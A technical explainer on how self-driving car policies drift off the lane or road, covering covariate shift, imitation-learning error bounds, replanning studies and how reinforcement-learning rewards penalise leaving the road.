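# How self-driving cars behave when they leave the lane or the road

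## What it means for a self-driving car to leave familiar conditions

A self-driving car is a road vehicle whose software does some or all of the steering, accelerating and braking. In many current designs, a neural network does much of that work. Engineers train it largely on recordings of competent driving, in which the car is nearly always in its lane, pointing along the road and moving at a sensible speed. The recordings contain far fewer examples of a car with two wheels on the grass, or of a road with no painted markings.

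### One car in one lane

A car 1.8 m wide, travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) down the middle of a lane 3.5 m wide, has 0.85 m between each side and the nearest line. If its heading is wrong by one degree and nothing corrects it, the car drifts sideways at about 0.44 m/s and reaches the line in roughly two seconds, after some 49 m of road. If the heading is wrong by three degrees, the car reaches the line in about two thirds of a second.

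The car's state is its position, heading and speed, together with the road and traffic around it. The software has only observations of this state, such as camera images, the car's own speed, and distances from a LiDAR, a sensor that measures range with laser light. The policy is the function that turns those observations into steering, throttle and braking, or into a planned path for a simpler controller to follow. Learned policies go back at least to ALVINN, a road-following network from 1989 that did the same job as modern policies but was much smaller. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) describes ALVINN's inputs as a camera image of 30 by 32 units and a laser range image of 8 by 32, which fed 29 hidden units and then 46 output units that encoded how sharply to turn.

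Behaviour cloning is still the dominant way to train self-driving cars, according to *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026). Engineers record an expert, human or automatic, and train a network to reproduce the expert's actions from the expert's observations. The training distribution consists of the states and observations in those recordings, weighted by how often each occurs.

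Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, describes one such distribution in unusual detail. Kieto trained a policy on 448 recordings of the autopilot in CARLA, a driving simulator, about 3.3 hours in all. About 89% of the quarter-second windows of data show straight driving, and the brake is on in 2% of them. Each recording began within 0.25 m of the lane centre and within 3 degrees of the lane's heading. On the example road, a car 0.25 m off centre still has 0.60 m to spare, so no recording in a data set like this one starts with a wheel on the line.

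Once the policy is driving, it works in a closed loop, where each action changes what it observes next. Small errors can therefore compound. Kieto's policy acts 20 times a second, and the example car would travel 1.25 m between decisions. An offline test compares the network's outputs with the expert's on recorded frames, so it only measures how well the network copies the expert in places where the expert went.

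A self-driving car can leave familiar conditions through what statisticians call covariate shift. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, define this as a change in p(x), the distribution of inputs, while p(y|x), the distribution of correct answers for a given input, stays the same. Their example is a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. In driving, the policy's own actions can also cause the shift by taking the car into states that the expert never visited. The correct steering for a car one metre left of centre has not changed, but the policy was trained on few or no examples of it.

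A state or observation that is rare in the training distribution, or absent from it, is out-of-distribution (OOD). Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) note in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that the field has no generally agreed precise definition of the term, and they distinguish a shift in conditions as a whole from the limits of a particular model's competence. Even without a shift, a model may do badly on an input that appeared only a handful of times in its finite training data. Recording more data may not solve every problem with rare situations. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) observe in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* that people respond inconsistently to unusual situations, so even where examples exist, they may conflict on what the car should do.

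Not every unfamiliar input matters, though. Sinha and colleagues argue for judging the whole robot in its feedback loop, rather than one component's accuracy on separate inputs. Suppose the example car's software places the lane one metre too far to the right. The car barely moves if the error lasts for a single frame, but if it lasts for several seconds, the car settles one metre to the right and crosses the lane line, because it had only 0.85 m of room on that side.

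### The wrong place, or no description of the place

People use "leaving the track" for two different events. In the first, the car is in the wrong place, such as over the edge line, on the verge or in the oncoming lane. In the second, the car is where it should be, but its perception system, which turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, no longer describes them accurately.

The drivable area is the surface on which the car may drive, whether or not it has lane markings. A car is in an off-road state when any part of it is outside that area. Lane loss occurs when the car's perception software does not detect a usable lane. Either can occur without the other, because an off-road state is defined by the car's position and lane loss by the software's output.

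| | Perception describes the place | Perception does not describe the place |
|---|---|---|
| **Car in the right place** | Centred in a marked lane, in daylight | Correctly placed on a newly resurfaced road that has no markings yet |
| **Car in the wrong place** | Two wheels over an edge line that the cameras see clearly | On a grass verge after a skid, with no lane in view |

The right response differs from case to case. On the resurfaced road, the car needs no correction, and swerving sharply towards a lane that isn't there would create danger. With two wheels over a visible line, the car needs to recover, that is, return to a state its normal policy can handle, and its perception system provides the information to do so. On the verge, it also needs to recover, but with much less information. One event can also cause the other. A car that has lost track of the lane may drift onto the grass,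 and a car at a steep angle to the road may have its front camera pointing at a hedge instead of the road.

The right-hand column also includes false descriptions. In roadworks, perception may report an old line or a seam of tar as the lane. This is harder to detect than lane loss, because other software can tell when the lane is missing. Sinha and colleagues note that classification networks are often confidently wrong on out-of-distribution data, so a high confidence score does little to rule out such an error.

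### Where lanes enter the system

How much lane loss matters depends on how the rest of the software uses lanes. The older design divides the software into modules. In the version Nebot and Berrio Perez describe, one layer locates the car, often using a high-definition (HD) map. Perception then finds objects and the drivable area, and prediction forecasts how other road users will move. Planning computes a path, and control converts it into steering, throttle and braking.

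Kapse's review puts lane identification in the perception stage. A simple planner might then draw a path midway between the two detected lines. If the lines are a metre off, the planner puts the path in the wrong place and the controller steers the car along it. Kapse calls this error propagation and gives the example of a misclassified traffic light that leads to a wrong path and possibly a collision. But engineers can inspect each module's output to find the fault. An empty lane output is easy to recognise, and they can write a rule for it. An HD map can also supply lanes that the paint doesn't show, if the car knows where it is on the map.

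An end-to-end policy turns sensor data into a path, or directly into control commands, and engineers train all of it together. Lane markings are part of the image, and they affect the steering in whatever way the policy learned during training. The policy may have no lane output that could go blank, and it still produces a path when shown a ploughed field. Rowe and colleagues do split their network into a perception backbone, which converts images into internal features, and a planning head, which converts those features into a series of positions and headings. But the features are learned numbers, and none of them has to represent the left lane line.

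Driving policies described as end-to-end vary in the inputs they receive. Kieto's policy receives camera and LiDAR data, but also 25 points along the lane centre, spaced 2 m apart and starting from the lane point nearest the car. The simulator computes these points from its own map and the car's true position, so the policy still receives them when the car leaves the road. Kieto saw the policy leave the lane or road and steer back, but classes this as an observation rather than a measurement. Whatever caused those returns, the policy still had good information about where the lane was, so they are weak evidence of how a car would behave if it left the lane without that information.

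### Who is driving, and where the system is meant to work

The consequences also depend on whether anybody is ready to take the wheel. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts systems into levels from 0, no automation, to 5, full automation under all conditions. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, in which the system does part of the driving while a person supervises throughout. If a camera fault prevents a Level 1 steering feature from detecting lane markings reliably, the feature switches itself off and the driver has to steer immediately. At Level 3 the system does all the driving under set conditions, but a person must be ready to take over when prompted. At Levels 4 and 5 nobody on board has that duty, so the system must handle its own failures.

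The level is a poor guide to the design of the software. Tesla has used end-to-end software both in customers' cars, where the driver supervises, and in the robotaxi pilot that it began in Austin in June 2025, at first with a safety driver in the passenger seat. Nebot and Berrio Perez contrast Tesla's camera-only approach with Waymo's driverless cars, which combine cameras, LiDAR and radar. Waymo's cars started in Austin within a limited area that the company later widened.

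A self-driving system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, weather and other conditions in which its makers designed it to work. An ODD can require clearly visible lane lines, but a car that briefly loses track of them has not necessarily left the ODD. SAE International gives the example of a Level 3 motorway feature with this requirement. When the paint is faded for a short stretch, the feature keeps driving for a while with the help of a digital map, other sensors or the vehicle ahead. When the lines later disappear for longer, it asks the person to take over.

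A car's operational design domain (ODD) is easy to confuse with the range of its training data. The ODD is the set of conditions the car is designed to handle, while an out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike the data its model was trained on. Hodge and colleagues illustrate the difference with a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's ODD, but a rare European sign that appears in only a few training images is inside the ODD and still OOD for the model. Similarly, a company might approve its cars for unmarked country lanes but have very few recordings of such lanes, so the cars would be allowed to drive there with hardly any relevant training data.

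When the normal driving policy cannot continue, a fallback takes over. It may bring the car to a minimal risk condition, which SAE International defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The car might stop in its own path or move out of traffic first. A system that treats every crossing of the edge line as an error could not pull onto a hard shoulder, because that requires crossing the line deliberately.

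### What counts as "off"

Definitions of leaving the lane or road vary by organisation. On US public roads, the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) counts a crash as a roadway departure if the vehicle crossed an edge line or a centre line, or otherwise left the travelled way. A car that crosses into oncoming traffic therefore counts even if all four wheels stay on the tarmac. According to the Rural Safety Center's page *Rural Roadway Departures*, such crashes killed an average of 19,158 people a year from 2016 to 2018, or 51% of all US traffic deaths. Nearly all of these deaths were in cars with human drivers. FHWA reports that head-on collisions, rollovers and collisions with trees account for over 70% of the fatal crashes, classified by most harmful event.

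Formula One is far more permissive. The FIA, the sport's governing body, says in its *2026 F1 driving standards guidelines* that a driver has left the track only when no part of the car remains in contact with it. The white lines count as part of the track, but the kerbs do not. If the example lane were a race track, and ignoring the thickness of the paint, the car would touch the line after moving 0.85 m sideways but would not leave the track until it had moved 2.65 m. Over the 1.8 m in between, a road-safety engineer would record a departure but a race steward would not. Even a car that has left the track completely may rejoin if it does so safely and gains no lasting advantage, according to RacingNews365.

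In a simulator, the programmer defines what counts as being off the road. Rowe and colleagues train simulated drivers with a reward that has several components, including terms for going off-road, collisions and comfort. They vary the weights at random so that some drivers are more cautious than others. The simulator's state consists of boxes for road users, lines for the map and the settings of the traffic lights. It does not include mud, loose gravel or the slope of a ditch, any of which could determine whether a real car gets back on the road.

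The speed of a test also limits what its result can show. Kieto makes no claims about real roads, and its autopilot drove the demonstrations at a target speed of 18 mph, about 8 m/s. At 25 m/s, the same heading error moves the car sideways about three times as fast.

Moving a driving policy from one setting to another takes deliberate work. Rowe and colleagues trained a policy in a simulator that draws vehicles as plain boxes and lane lines as thin strips, so it had never seen a photograph of a street. To adapt it, they kept the planning head unchanged and retrained only the perception backbone on pairs of simulated and real images. In HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator, the adapted policy did about as well as a policy of the same design trained the usual way, on human driving, but both completed only about half the route on average (50.1% and 49.8%, respectively).

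## How small steering errors carry a policy off the road

A network can copy an expert's steering almost perfectly on recorded frames and still drive a car off the road, because when it controls the car, each mistake changes the frames it sees next.

### From a slight steering error to an unfamiliar view

The example car is again travelling at 25 m/s with 0.85 m to spare on each side. Suppose it has 2.8 m between its axles and the policy holds the front wheels a tenth of a degree too far to the left. The car follows a gentle curve, and its distance from the lane centre grows with the square of the time. Without a correction, it reaches the line after about 2.1 seconds, or 42 decisions at 20 a second. If another policy made errors of the same size but randomly to the left and right, they would largely cancel out. An offline test that reports only the average size of the errors would give both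 policies the same result.

Normally the policy corrects the drift long before the car reaches the line. As the car moves left, the lane lines shift in the camera image, and the policy steers right, as the expert did in similar images. This depends on the recordings containing such images. If the expert rarely strayed more than 0.25 m from the lane centre, the policy has to extrapolate when the car is 0.8 m off centre. Its steering is likely to be less accurate there, and the error may push the car further out, where the recordings contain even fewer examples. The policy's own actions thus cause covariate shift.

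### The quadratic bound

In 2010, Ross and Bagnell worked out how much harm small steering errors can do. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) restated that result in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* and added a condition under which the harm stays small. Let e be the policy's error rate, the chance per step that it chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the states the expert visits. The drive lasts T steps, and each step gets a penalty between 0 and 1, where 1 is the worst.

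Until its first error, the policy has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in the expert's states, where the offline error rate e applies. After the first error that rate may no longer hold, so the proof assigns the maximum cost of 1 to every remaining step. Over a drive of T steps, the chances of an error at each step add up to eT, and an error can affect at most T steps. The expected extra cost is therefore at most eT × T, or eT².

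At 20 decisions a second, a one-minute drive has 1,200 steps. Suppose e is 0.0001, or one error in 10,000 decisions, and errors are equally likely at any step. On average, an error comes halfway through and spoils the rest of the drive, so the expected loss is about eT²/2, or 72 steps, which is 3.6 seconds. The bound, eT², gives 144 steps because it allows for errors that all come at the start. If the policy instead corrects each error within 20 steps, or one second, the expected loss falls to 0.0001 × 1,200 × 20, or 2.4 steps.

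The gap widens on longer drives. Over two minutes, the loss without recovery roughly quadruples to 288 steps, while the loss with recovery only doubles to 4.8. Over an hour, the quadratic formula stops being valid because it gives more steps than the drive contains. By direct calculation, the car would spend about 52 of the 60 minutes off course without recovery, and about seven seconds with it.

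No one can improve on the quadratic growth without further assumptions. Ross and colleagues cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one. With the same error rate and 1,200 items, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 67 expected mistakes when the model works from its own earlier outputs. An offline test, which always supplies the correct previous item, would average 0.12 mistakes.

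Ross and colleagues also proved the linear version. If an expert could take over after any single wrong action and keep the extra cost below u, the expected extra cost of the whole drive is at most uTe. With u = 20, this gives the 2.4 steps above. The value of u may be small on a flat verge, but next to a ditch one wrong action could ruin the rest of the drive, which would make u close to T and the bound quadratic again.

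The e in the linear bound is the error rate in the states that the policy itself reaches. If a policy errs once in 10,000 decisions near the lane centre but once in ten a metre off centre, the lower rate cannot be used as e, even if an expert could easily rescue the car. Ross and colleagues' training method, DAgger, reduces the off-centre error rate by having the expert label the states that the learner visits.

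### When longer drives do not need more recordings

For more than a decade, many researchers expected behaviour cloning to do badly on long tasks because of the quadratic bound. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that it does much better under certain conditions. They analysed training with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy more heavily when it gave the expert's actual action a lower probability.

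Errors can be measured over whole drives instead of single steps. Suppose the policy starts from the same place as a deterministic expert, which always does the same thing in the same state. The two go through the same states until they first choose different actions. The chance that they ever disagree during a drive is therefore the same whether we follow the expert's car or the policy's, so the calculation doesn't have to account for differences between the states they visit. If R is the most reward a drive can earn, the policy's expected reward is below the expert's by at most R times that chance.

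The chance of a disagreement shrinks as the number of recorded drives, n, grows. If training selects from N possible policies, then with probability at least 1 − δ the shortfall is at most 8R log(2N/δ)/n. The length of the drive does not appear in this formula. With a million possible policies and δ = 0.05, about 1,400 recorded drives would keep the shortfall below a tenth of R, whether each drive lasted a minute or an hour. A real network has far more than a million possible settings, so this example only illustrates the formula.

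This is consistent with the older bound, which holds e fixed as the drive gets longer. In the one-minute example, e = 0.0001 means a roughly 12% chance that something goes wrong. At the same e, a two-minute drive has a roughly 24% chance, and an error can spoil up to twice as many steps, so the bound quadruples. But recordings twice as long also contain twice as many examples to learn from. Under Foster and colleagues' conditions, the same number of recordings can therefore keep the chance at 12%, so the bound only doubles.

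These conditions are hard for a car to meet. The set of possible policies must include one that behaves exactly as the expert does. A camera-only network that copies a simulator's autopilot may not meet this condition, because the autopilot can read the exact state of the simulated world. If even the best available policy makes some errors in states the expert visits, the quadratic penalty can return, although Foster and colleagues avoid it under a stricter measure of the mismatch. The policy must also use the same network at every step, or at least share most of its parameters between steps. When the expert's choices are partly random, as a human driver's are, the number of recordings needed can again grow with the square of the drive's length.

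Foster and colleagues tested the idea on a toy car that moves forward through a grid and can stay in its lane or move one lane left or right. A collision permanently ends the car's progress. The policy's performance fell only slightly as the route got longer, which they attribute to longer routes requiring a more complex expert. So a policy that copies the expert accurately enough can avoid quadratic losses even when the car cannot recover from a collision. Real steering, however, is continuous rather than a choice among three actions.

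### Why continuous steering is harder

The quadratic bound and Foster and colleagues' result both depend on how often the policy's action exactly equals the expert's. If the expert steers 2.00 degrees and the policy steers 2.01, that counts as an error. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a learner's average error can be arbitrarily small even when it practically never matches the expert exactly. The error rate e is then 1, and the quadratic bound for a one-minute drive is 1.44 million lost steps, although the drive has only 1,200 steps. A useful theory of steering has to account for how large the errors are and how they grow.

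In the worst case, small steering errors grow exponentially. Simchowitz and colleagues constructed a family of problems in which the error while driving exceeds the error on the expert's data by a factor of at least 1.05 to the power T, where T is the number of steps, apart from constants and up to a ceiling. An error that grows by 5% a step doubles about every 14 steps. At that rate, the example car's offset would grow from one millimetre to 0.85 m in about seven seconds. The 1.05 comes from a mathematical construction, however, and is not a property of vehicles.

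The error grows because the expert's recordings don't show how the system responds off course. In a simplified version, x is the distance off course, and at each step the system multiplies x by either 1.1 or −1.1 and then adds the policy's action. The expert always stays at x = 0, so its recordings are the same for both multipliers. A policy that responds with −1.1x cancels the error completely if the multiplier is 1.1, but if it is −1.1, the policy turns x into −2.2x, more than doubling the error at every step. Responding with +1.1x has the opposite problem, and doing nothing lets the error grow by 10% a step in both cases. No fixed multiple of x shrinks the error for both multipliers. For a car, the equivalent might be recordings made entirely on dry tarmac, which don't show how the car responds to steering on wet grass.

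That version drifts even when left alone, but in the full proof Simchowitz and colleagues use systems in which disturbances die out, both when nobody acts and when the expert is in control. Doing nothing would be safe in these systems, but it would not copy the expert in the situations the recordings cover. Any smooth policy that does copy the expert in those situations makes at least one of the candidate systems unstable. In simulations of this kind of system, a standard behaviour-cloning policy did worse in closed loop as its error on held-out recordings fell, and purely random actions did better than the learned policies.

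The theorem covers policies that are smooth, have no memory and add either no randomness or the same randomness in every state, and it assumes that the learner doesn't know how the system responds and can't experiment. Dropping some of these restrictions can help. In the simulations, the standard policy did worse than both diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually refining random noise, and action-chunking policies, which commit to several actions before using a new observation. If the recordings spread smoothly over a region around the expert's usual path, and the expert's steering makes disturbances die out, the penalty grows only in proportion to T, even for plain behaviour cloning. But if the system is unstable when left alone and the recordings lack such a spread, there are problems on which the penalty grows exponentially for every method that learns only from the recordings.

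With the steering wheel held straight, a car's heading error stays constant and the car drifts sideways at a steady rate. Errors also don't usually grow exponentially when a policy copies continuous actions. When Foster and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged walker with six continuous controls, its performance relative to the expert hardly changed between 50 and 500 steps. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that low error on recordings cannot guarantee safe steering, but they did not show that policies with low error usually steer unsafely.

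### What driving networks do once off course

Tests on recorded street scenes gave intermediate results, with errors building up within seconds in a minority of cases. In *Rectify, Don't Regret*, Yadav, Bohn and Meisen (2026) trained networks to predict several possible paths for a car over the next six seconds and assign each a probability. In the tests, the car followed a predicted path for a set time, and the network then predicted again from the car's new position. The table gives the percentage of tests in which the car left the road. The first three columns of results are for networks that learned only from recorded positions.

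| Recordings | One 6 s plan | New plan every 2 s | New plan every 0.5 s | Every 0.5 s, after training that included the network's own drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 1.02% | 1.13% | 5.65% | 1.86% |
| DeepScenario | 7.26% | 5.64% | 22.28% | 8.62% |
| Argoverse 2 | 11.76% | 13.66% | 16.67% | 15.07% |

Frequent replanning made the network perform worse here, even though it had more chances to correct itself. A network that plans every half second makes 12 predictions in six seconds, and 11 of them start from a position that its own earlier predictions produced. Because the network design was the same, the last column suggests that the shortage of such positions in training caused most of the decline on nuScenes and DeepScenario. The difference is smaller on Argoverse 2, where the recordings contain five times as many positions per second. Yadav and colleagues suspect that this finer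 detail limits drift.

The main fault they describe is too little correction. In one example, the network trained only on recordings let the car drift gradually sideways until it left the lane. Sideways movements almost never exceeded the comfort limits, so a check for sudden swerves would have missed the drift. On nuScenes, with a new plan every half second, the two training methods' collision rates differed only after the first 1.5 seconds, so a shorter test would have found no difference.

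Old steering commands are another possible cause. If a policy commits to eight actions at a time and carries out 20 a second, the eighth is based on an image 0.35 seconds old, and the example car has travelled almost 9 m since then. Yadav and colleagues did not isolate this effect, but their networks left the road less often when they kept each plan for two seconds than when they replaced it every half second. In those tests, replanning from drifted positions did more harm than following an older plan. Old commands would probably matter more on a real road, where wind or ice can move the car between plans. In the tests, the car moved exactly along the predicted path.

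A network may also choose a bad path with high confidence. The probabilities of its candidate paths add up to one, so they only rank the candidates against each other. If every candidate leads further into a field, one of them still gets the highest probability, possibly 90%. Yadav and colleagues did not measure how often this happened.

### A policy that found its way back

Kieto's experiment in CARLA is an informal counter-example. The network is small, with about 1.36 million parameters, and was trained on 236,882 short windows of autopilot driving in two simulated towns. It receives the car's own motion as well as camera images, LiDAR data and the simulator's lane points, and it uses the last five frames, a quarter of a second, for each decision. On held-out frames, its steering differed from the autopilot's by an average of 0.013 on a scale from −1 to 1. Those frames came from the same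 recordings as the training data, so this result is weak evidence of how well the network would steer on new routes.

In closed loop the policy was alone on the road, with no human or safety controller to step in. Kieto reports that it drove for hours without a collision, on both training routes and new ones. The policy made 20 decisions a second, or 72,000 an hour, and at the error rate in the worked example, the chance of making no errors in an hour is less than one in a thousand. Since its steering was usually slightly wrong, it must have been correcting small deviations all the time. Its training data included such corrections, because each recording began with a small random offset (at most 0.25 m and 3 degrees) and the autopilot steered back to the lane centre.

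The larger recoveries, in which the car returned after leaving the lane or the road altogether, are harder to explain. Kieto checked whether the policy could have learned them from examples. The project collected 4,350 windows of recovery driving, but only on 17 May 2026, a week after the date of the released policy. The training data also contained no DAgger recordings, so the small random starts were its only deliberate examples of a car off course.

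These recoveries are only an observation, because Kieto does not report how often the car failed to return or how far it strayed. Kieto hypothesizes that the corrections learned from small offsets extend to larger ones with the help of the LiDAR data and the lane points, and proposes a controlled test of this.

The lane points may have made the off-road states less unfamiliar to the policy than they would have been with only a camera. If a car on a straight road is parallel to the lane but 0.25 m off centre, the lane point 10 m ahead is at an angle of about 1.4 degrees. At 2 m off centre the angle is about 11 degrees, which the policy could also have encountered on a bend, where steering towards the point is likewise correct. The camera did not provide independent evidence of the lane, because the simulator drew route markers on the road during data collection and the camera recorded them.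 Kieto has not yet tested the policy without the lane points and markers.

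## How training penalises leaving the road

A policy trained by behaviour cloning learns what the expert did, but not what a different action would have led to, so nothing in its training marks grass as worse than tarmac. Reinforcement learning supplies that information. The policy drives, usually in a simulator, and receives a score after every step. The training algorithm then makes the actions that led to higher scores more likely. A designer writes the scoring rule and so has to decide how heavily to penalise leaving the road.

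### Reward, discounting and termination

The score for one step is the reward. One drive, from the moment the simulator places the car on the map until the drive ends, is an episode, and researchers call the learning driver an agent. Training aims to maximise the return, the sum of an episode's rewards in which later rewards count for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, commonly 0.99. At that value, a reward counts half as much if it comes 69 steps later, which is about 3.4 seconds at 20 steps a second. The weights 1, 0.99, 0.99² and so on add up to 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100, so an agent that earns 1 on every step forever has a return of 100.

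When leaving the road ends the episode, the agent can collect no more reward. An agent earning 1 per step then loses about 100 in future reward, even if there is no separate penalty for leaving. The loss depends on what the agent would have earned, so in slow traffic that yields 0.1 per step, it is only about 10.

MetaDrive, a driving simulator, treats running out of time differently from leaving the road. According to its documentation page *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*, it reports a time limit as a truncation rather than a termination unless the user changes the setting. After a truncation, the learning algorithm can add an estimate of the reward the car would have received had it kept driving, whereas after a termination it adds no future reward.

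Discounting applies per simulation step, not per second, so the same penalty for leaving the road is a weaker deterrent in a simulator that takes more steps each second. If the car will leave the road in five seconds and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the penalty is multiplied by 0.61 at 10 steps a second and by 0.37 at 20 steps a second.

### Four ways to charge for leaving

A designer can subtract a fixed amount from the reward when the car leaves the road, subtract an amount on every step it stays off the road, multiply its reward for progress by a factor below 1, or end the episode. Published reward functions often combine several of these.

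The standard environment in MetaDrive pays for progress along the lane, with a small bonus for speed:

reward = 1.0 × (dₜ − dₜ₋₁) + 0.1 × vₜ/v_max

Here d is the car's position along the lane in metres, v is its speed and v_max is 80 km/h. If the simulator takes 20 steps a second, a car at 20 m/s covers 1 m per step and earns a reward of 1.09. When the car leaves the road, it receives −5 for that step instead, and by default the episode ends. The car loses 5 plus about 109 in future reward, so ending the episode accounts for roughly 96% of the total loss.

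Users can set the simulator not to end the episode when the car leaves the road. The code then returns a reward of −5 on every step the car spends off the road, instead of only once. One second on the grass therefore brings a total penalty of 100 before discounting, rather than 5. The simulator also reports a separate safety cost of 1 for each of those steps, which does not affect the reward.

An optional multiplier, off by default, scales the reward for progress by 1 − 2|y|/w, with a minimum of 0, where y is the car's distance from the lane centre and w is the lane's width. The reward falls to 51% of its usual value when the example car touches the edge of its 3.5 m lane, 0.85 m off centre, and to zero at 1.75 m off centre.

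Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, rely mainly on multiplication and termination:

reward = RCₜ × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

RCₜ is the share of the route, in percentage points, that the agent completes in that step. Each factor p equals 1 while the agent obeys a rule such as the speed limit, and is lower while it breaks the rule. A major infraction ends the episode. T is 1 for collisions and running red lights and 0 for everything else, so when leaving the road ends the episode, the agent can earn no more reward for progress but receives no extra penalty.

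On a 1.5 km route, one percentage point is 15 m, so a car moving at 10 m/s with 20 steps a second earns about 0.033 points per step. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Jaeger and colleagues use, its discounted future reward is about 3.3 points, even if most of the route is still ahead. The agent loses those 3.3 points on termination, and a T of 1 would increase the loss by just under a third.

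In *Dreaming Across Towns* (Khanzada and Kwon, 2026), which trains agents in CARLA, the episode ends only after the car has been off the road continuously for 1.0 s, so the agent has some time to return. The reward subtracts 20 for every step off the road and 500 for a collision. Each step lasts 0.05 s, so the penalty for a full second off the road is 400. The reward also subtracts 10 times the square of the car's distance from its planned path, with the distance capped at 1.5 m. Being at least that far from the path adds 22.5 to the penalty at each step, which brings the total for the second to 850 before discounting.

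In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings, so there is no running simulator to stop, but the training target can still treat an episode as over. *Beyond Policy Support* (Selim, Cipriani and Johansson, 2026) scores stretches of driving that last 3.2 seconds, or 32 steps. Normally the target is the discounted reward from those steps plus 0.99³² times an estimate of later reward. If the car collides or goes more than 0.5 m outside the drivable area at any point, the target is −5, with no later reward added.

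If perfect driving earned 1 per step, a good stretch would contribute about 27.5 and the rewards after it about 72.5. A violation of more than 0.5 m would then lower the target from 100 to −5, whether the car crossed that limit in the first tenth of a second or the last. For milder faults, Selim and colleagues mostly use multipliers, and they add a penalty when the car comes close to the limit.

*Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games* (Afonso, Leite and colleagues, 2025) uses a racing game in which the reward is a weighted sum of four terms, covering speed, leaving the track, position across the track and alignment with the track ahead. A test drive counts as a success if the car completes a lap, as off-road if it leaves the track, and as a timeout if it does neither in the time allowed.

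### When driving off the road pays

A penalty for leaving the road deters an agent only if staying gives a higher return. Suppose an agent receives a net reward of −0.1 for each step on the road. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, staying indefinitely gives a return of −10. If leaving incurs a penalty of 5 and ends the episode, the agent's return is 5 higher if it drives off immediately than if it stays. To make staying the better choice, the designer would have to raise the exit penalty above 10 or remove the running loss.

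Penalties for imperfect driving can make the total reward negative. A second MetaDrive environment, which uses recorded traffic, subtracts reward for distance from the recorded path and for pointing the wrong way. To stabilise training, its default settings raise any negative total to zero. The code applies the penalties for crashes, solid lines and leaving the road after this step, so they still count.

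One of these reward schemes could still make leaving the road worthwhile. A car on a solid line receives −1 per step, for a total of −100 if it never gets off the line, while a car that leaves the road receives −5. Returning to the lane would be better than either, but an agent that has not yet learned to do that could learn to leave the road first.

CaRL avoids the problem by multiplying progress by factors between 0 and 1, so the result cannot be negative. Continuing to drive is therefore never worse than ending the episode, apart from the small risk of incurring T. Similarly, Selim and colleagues keep their multipliers at 0.1 or above so that poor driving earns less reward without making progress count against the car.

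The penalties for different ways of ending an episode also have to be balanced against each other. Under the formula that Khanzada and Kwon published, a car that is 1.5 m from its path and cannot return receives a total penalty of 850 over the second before its episode ends. If it hits something after one step outside, the total is only 542.50. Crashing would therefore reduce that car's penalty, although this follows from the arithmetic and their agents are not known to have learned it. The obvious remedy is to raise the collision penalty or lower the off-road penalty.

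### When standing still pays

A very large exit penalty creates a different problem. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each step in which it drives forward along the road and nothing while it stands still. When it leaves the road, it receives the penalty and the episode ends. A beginner leaves on one step in 20 on average, and a skilled driver on one step in 2,000. With γ = 0.99, their expected returns are:

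| | Penalty of 5 | Penalty of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 12 | −68 |
| Skilled driver | 95 | 90 |
| Standing still | 0 | 0 |

The larger penalty hardly affects the skilled driver, but it makes the beginner's driving worse than standing still. In this example, driving is better than standing still as long as the penalty is below the average number of steps the agent completes before the step on which it leaves the road. That average is 19 for the beginner and 1,999 for the skilled driver. A beginner that stops moving gets no practice at steering, so it may never improve enough to make driving the better choice.

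Jaeger and colleagues recommend keeping T small for this reason. They also describe a reward by Lu and colleagues that penalised collisions and leaving the road but did not reward progress. A car that never moved would get the best possible score in traffic that reacts to it. Lu and colleagues' model still learned to drive. Jaeger and colleagues attribute this to the model also learning from recorded human driving, and to the other cars replaying recorded paths, which meant they would hit a car that stayed still.

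Designers can penalise a car heavily for standing still. In Khanzada and Kwon's reward, a stationary car loses 2 points per step for being nearly stopped and another 5 for being 5 m/s below the target speed. These penalties total 1,400 over the 10 seconds before the episode ends, compared with 850 for a second off the road. An agent that could only choose between the two would therefore score higher by leaving the road.

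### Raising the penalty in a racing game

The racing study shows how trained agents drove as the weight on the off-road penalty increased. Afonso and colleagues tested whether a language model could tune the reward. OpenAI's o3 proposed weights, then revised them after receiving a summary of how the resulting agent drove. After five rounds of feedback, 80.4% of test drives were successful. For comparison, a human expert also tuned the weights using the same kind of summary.

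An appendix lists weights and results round by round as an example of a prompt for the model. The results, however, match the human expert's. They are for test drives with five random seeds, 50 drives per seed:

| Off-road weight | Track-alignment weight | Completed a lap | Left the track | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0.0% | 6.0% | 94.0% |
| −1 | 1 | 13.6% | 83.2% | 3.2% |
| −10 | 1 | 66.0% | 29.2% | 4.8% |
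| −20 | 1 | 86.8% | 11.2% | 2.0% |
| −50 | 1 | 93.6% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| −100 | 1 | 26.0% | 22.0% | 52.0% |

The −20 row is a reconstruction because the appendix repeats the −10 results there, apparently by mistake. The paper's summary table gives 86.8% for that round, and the order of the rounds suggests that this figure belongs to −20.

The first two rows have the same off-road weight, and the difference between them comes from the track-alignment reward. Without that reward, the agent never completed a lap, yet it left the track on only 6% of drives, about as rarely as the best agents in the table. A car that makes little progress has few chances to leave the track, so the exit rate is hard to interpret without the lap completion rate.

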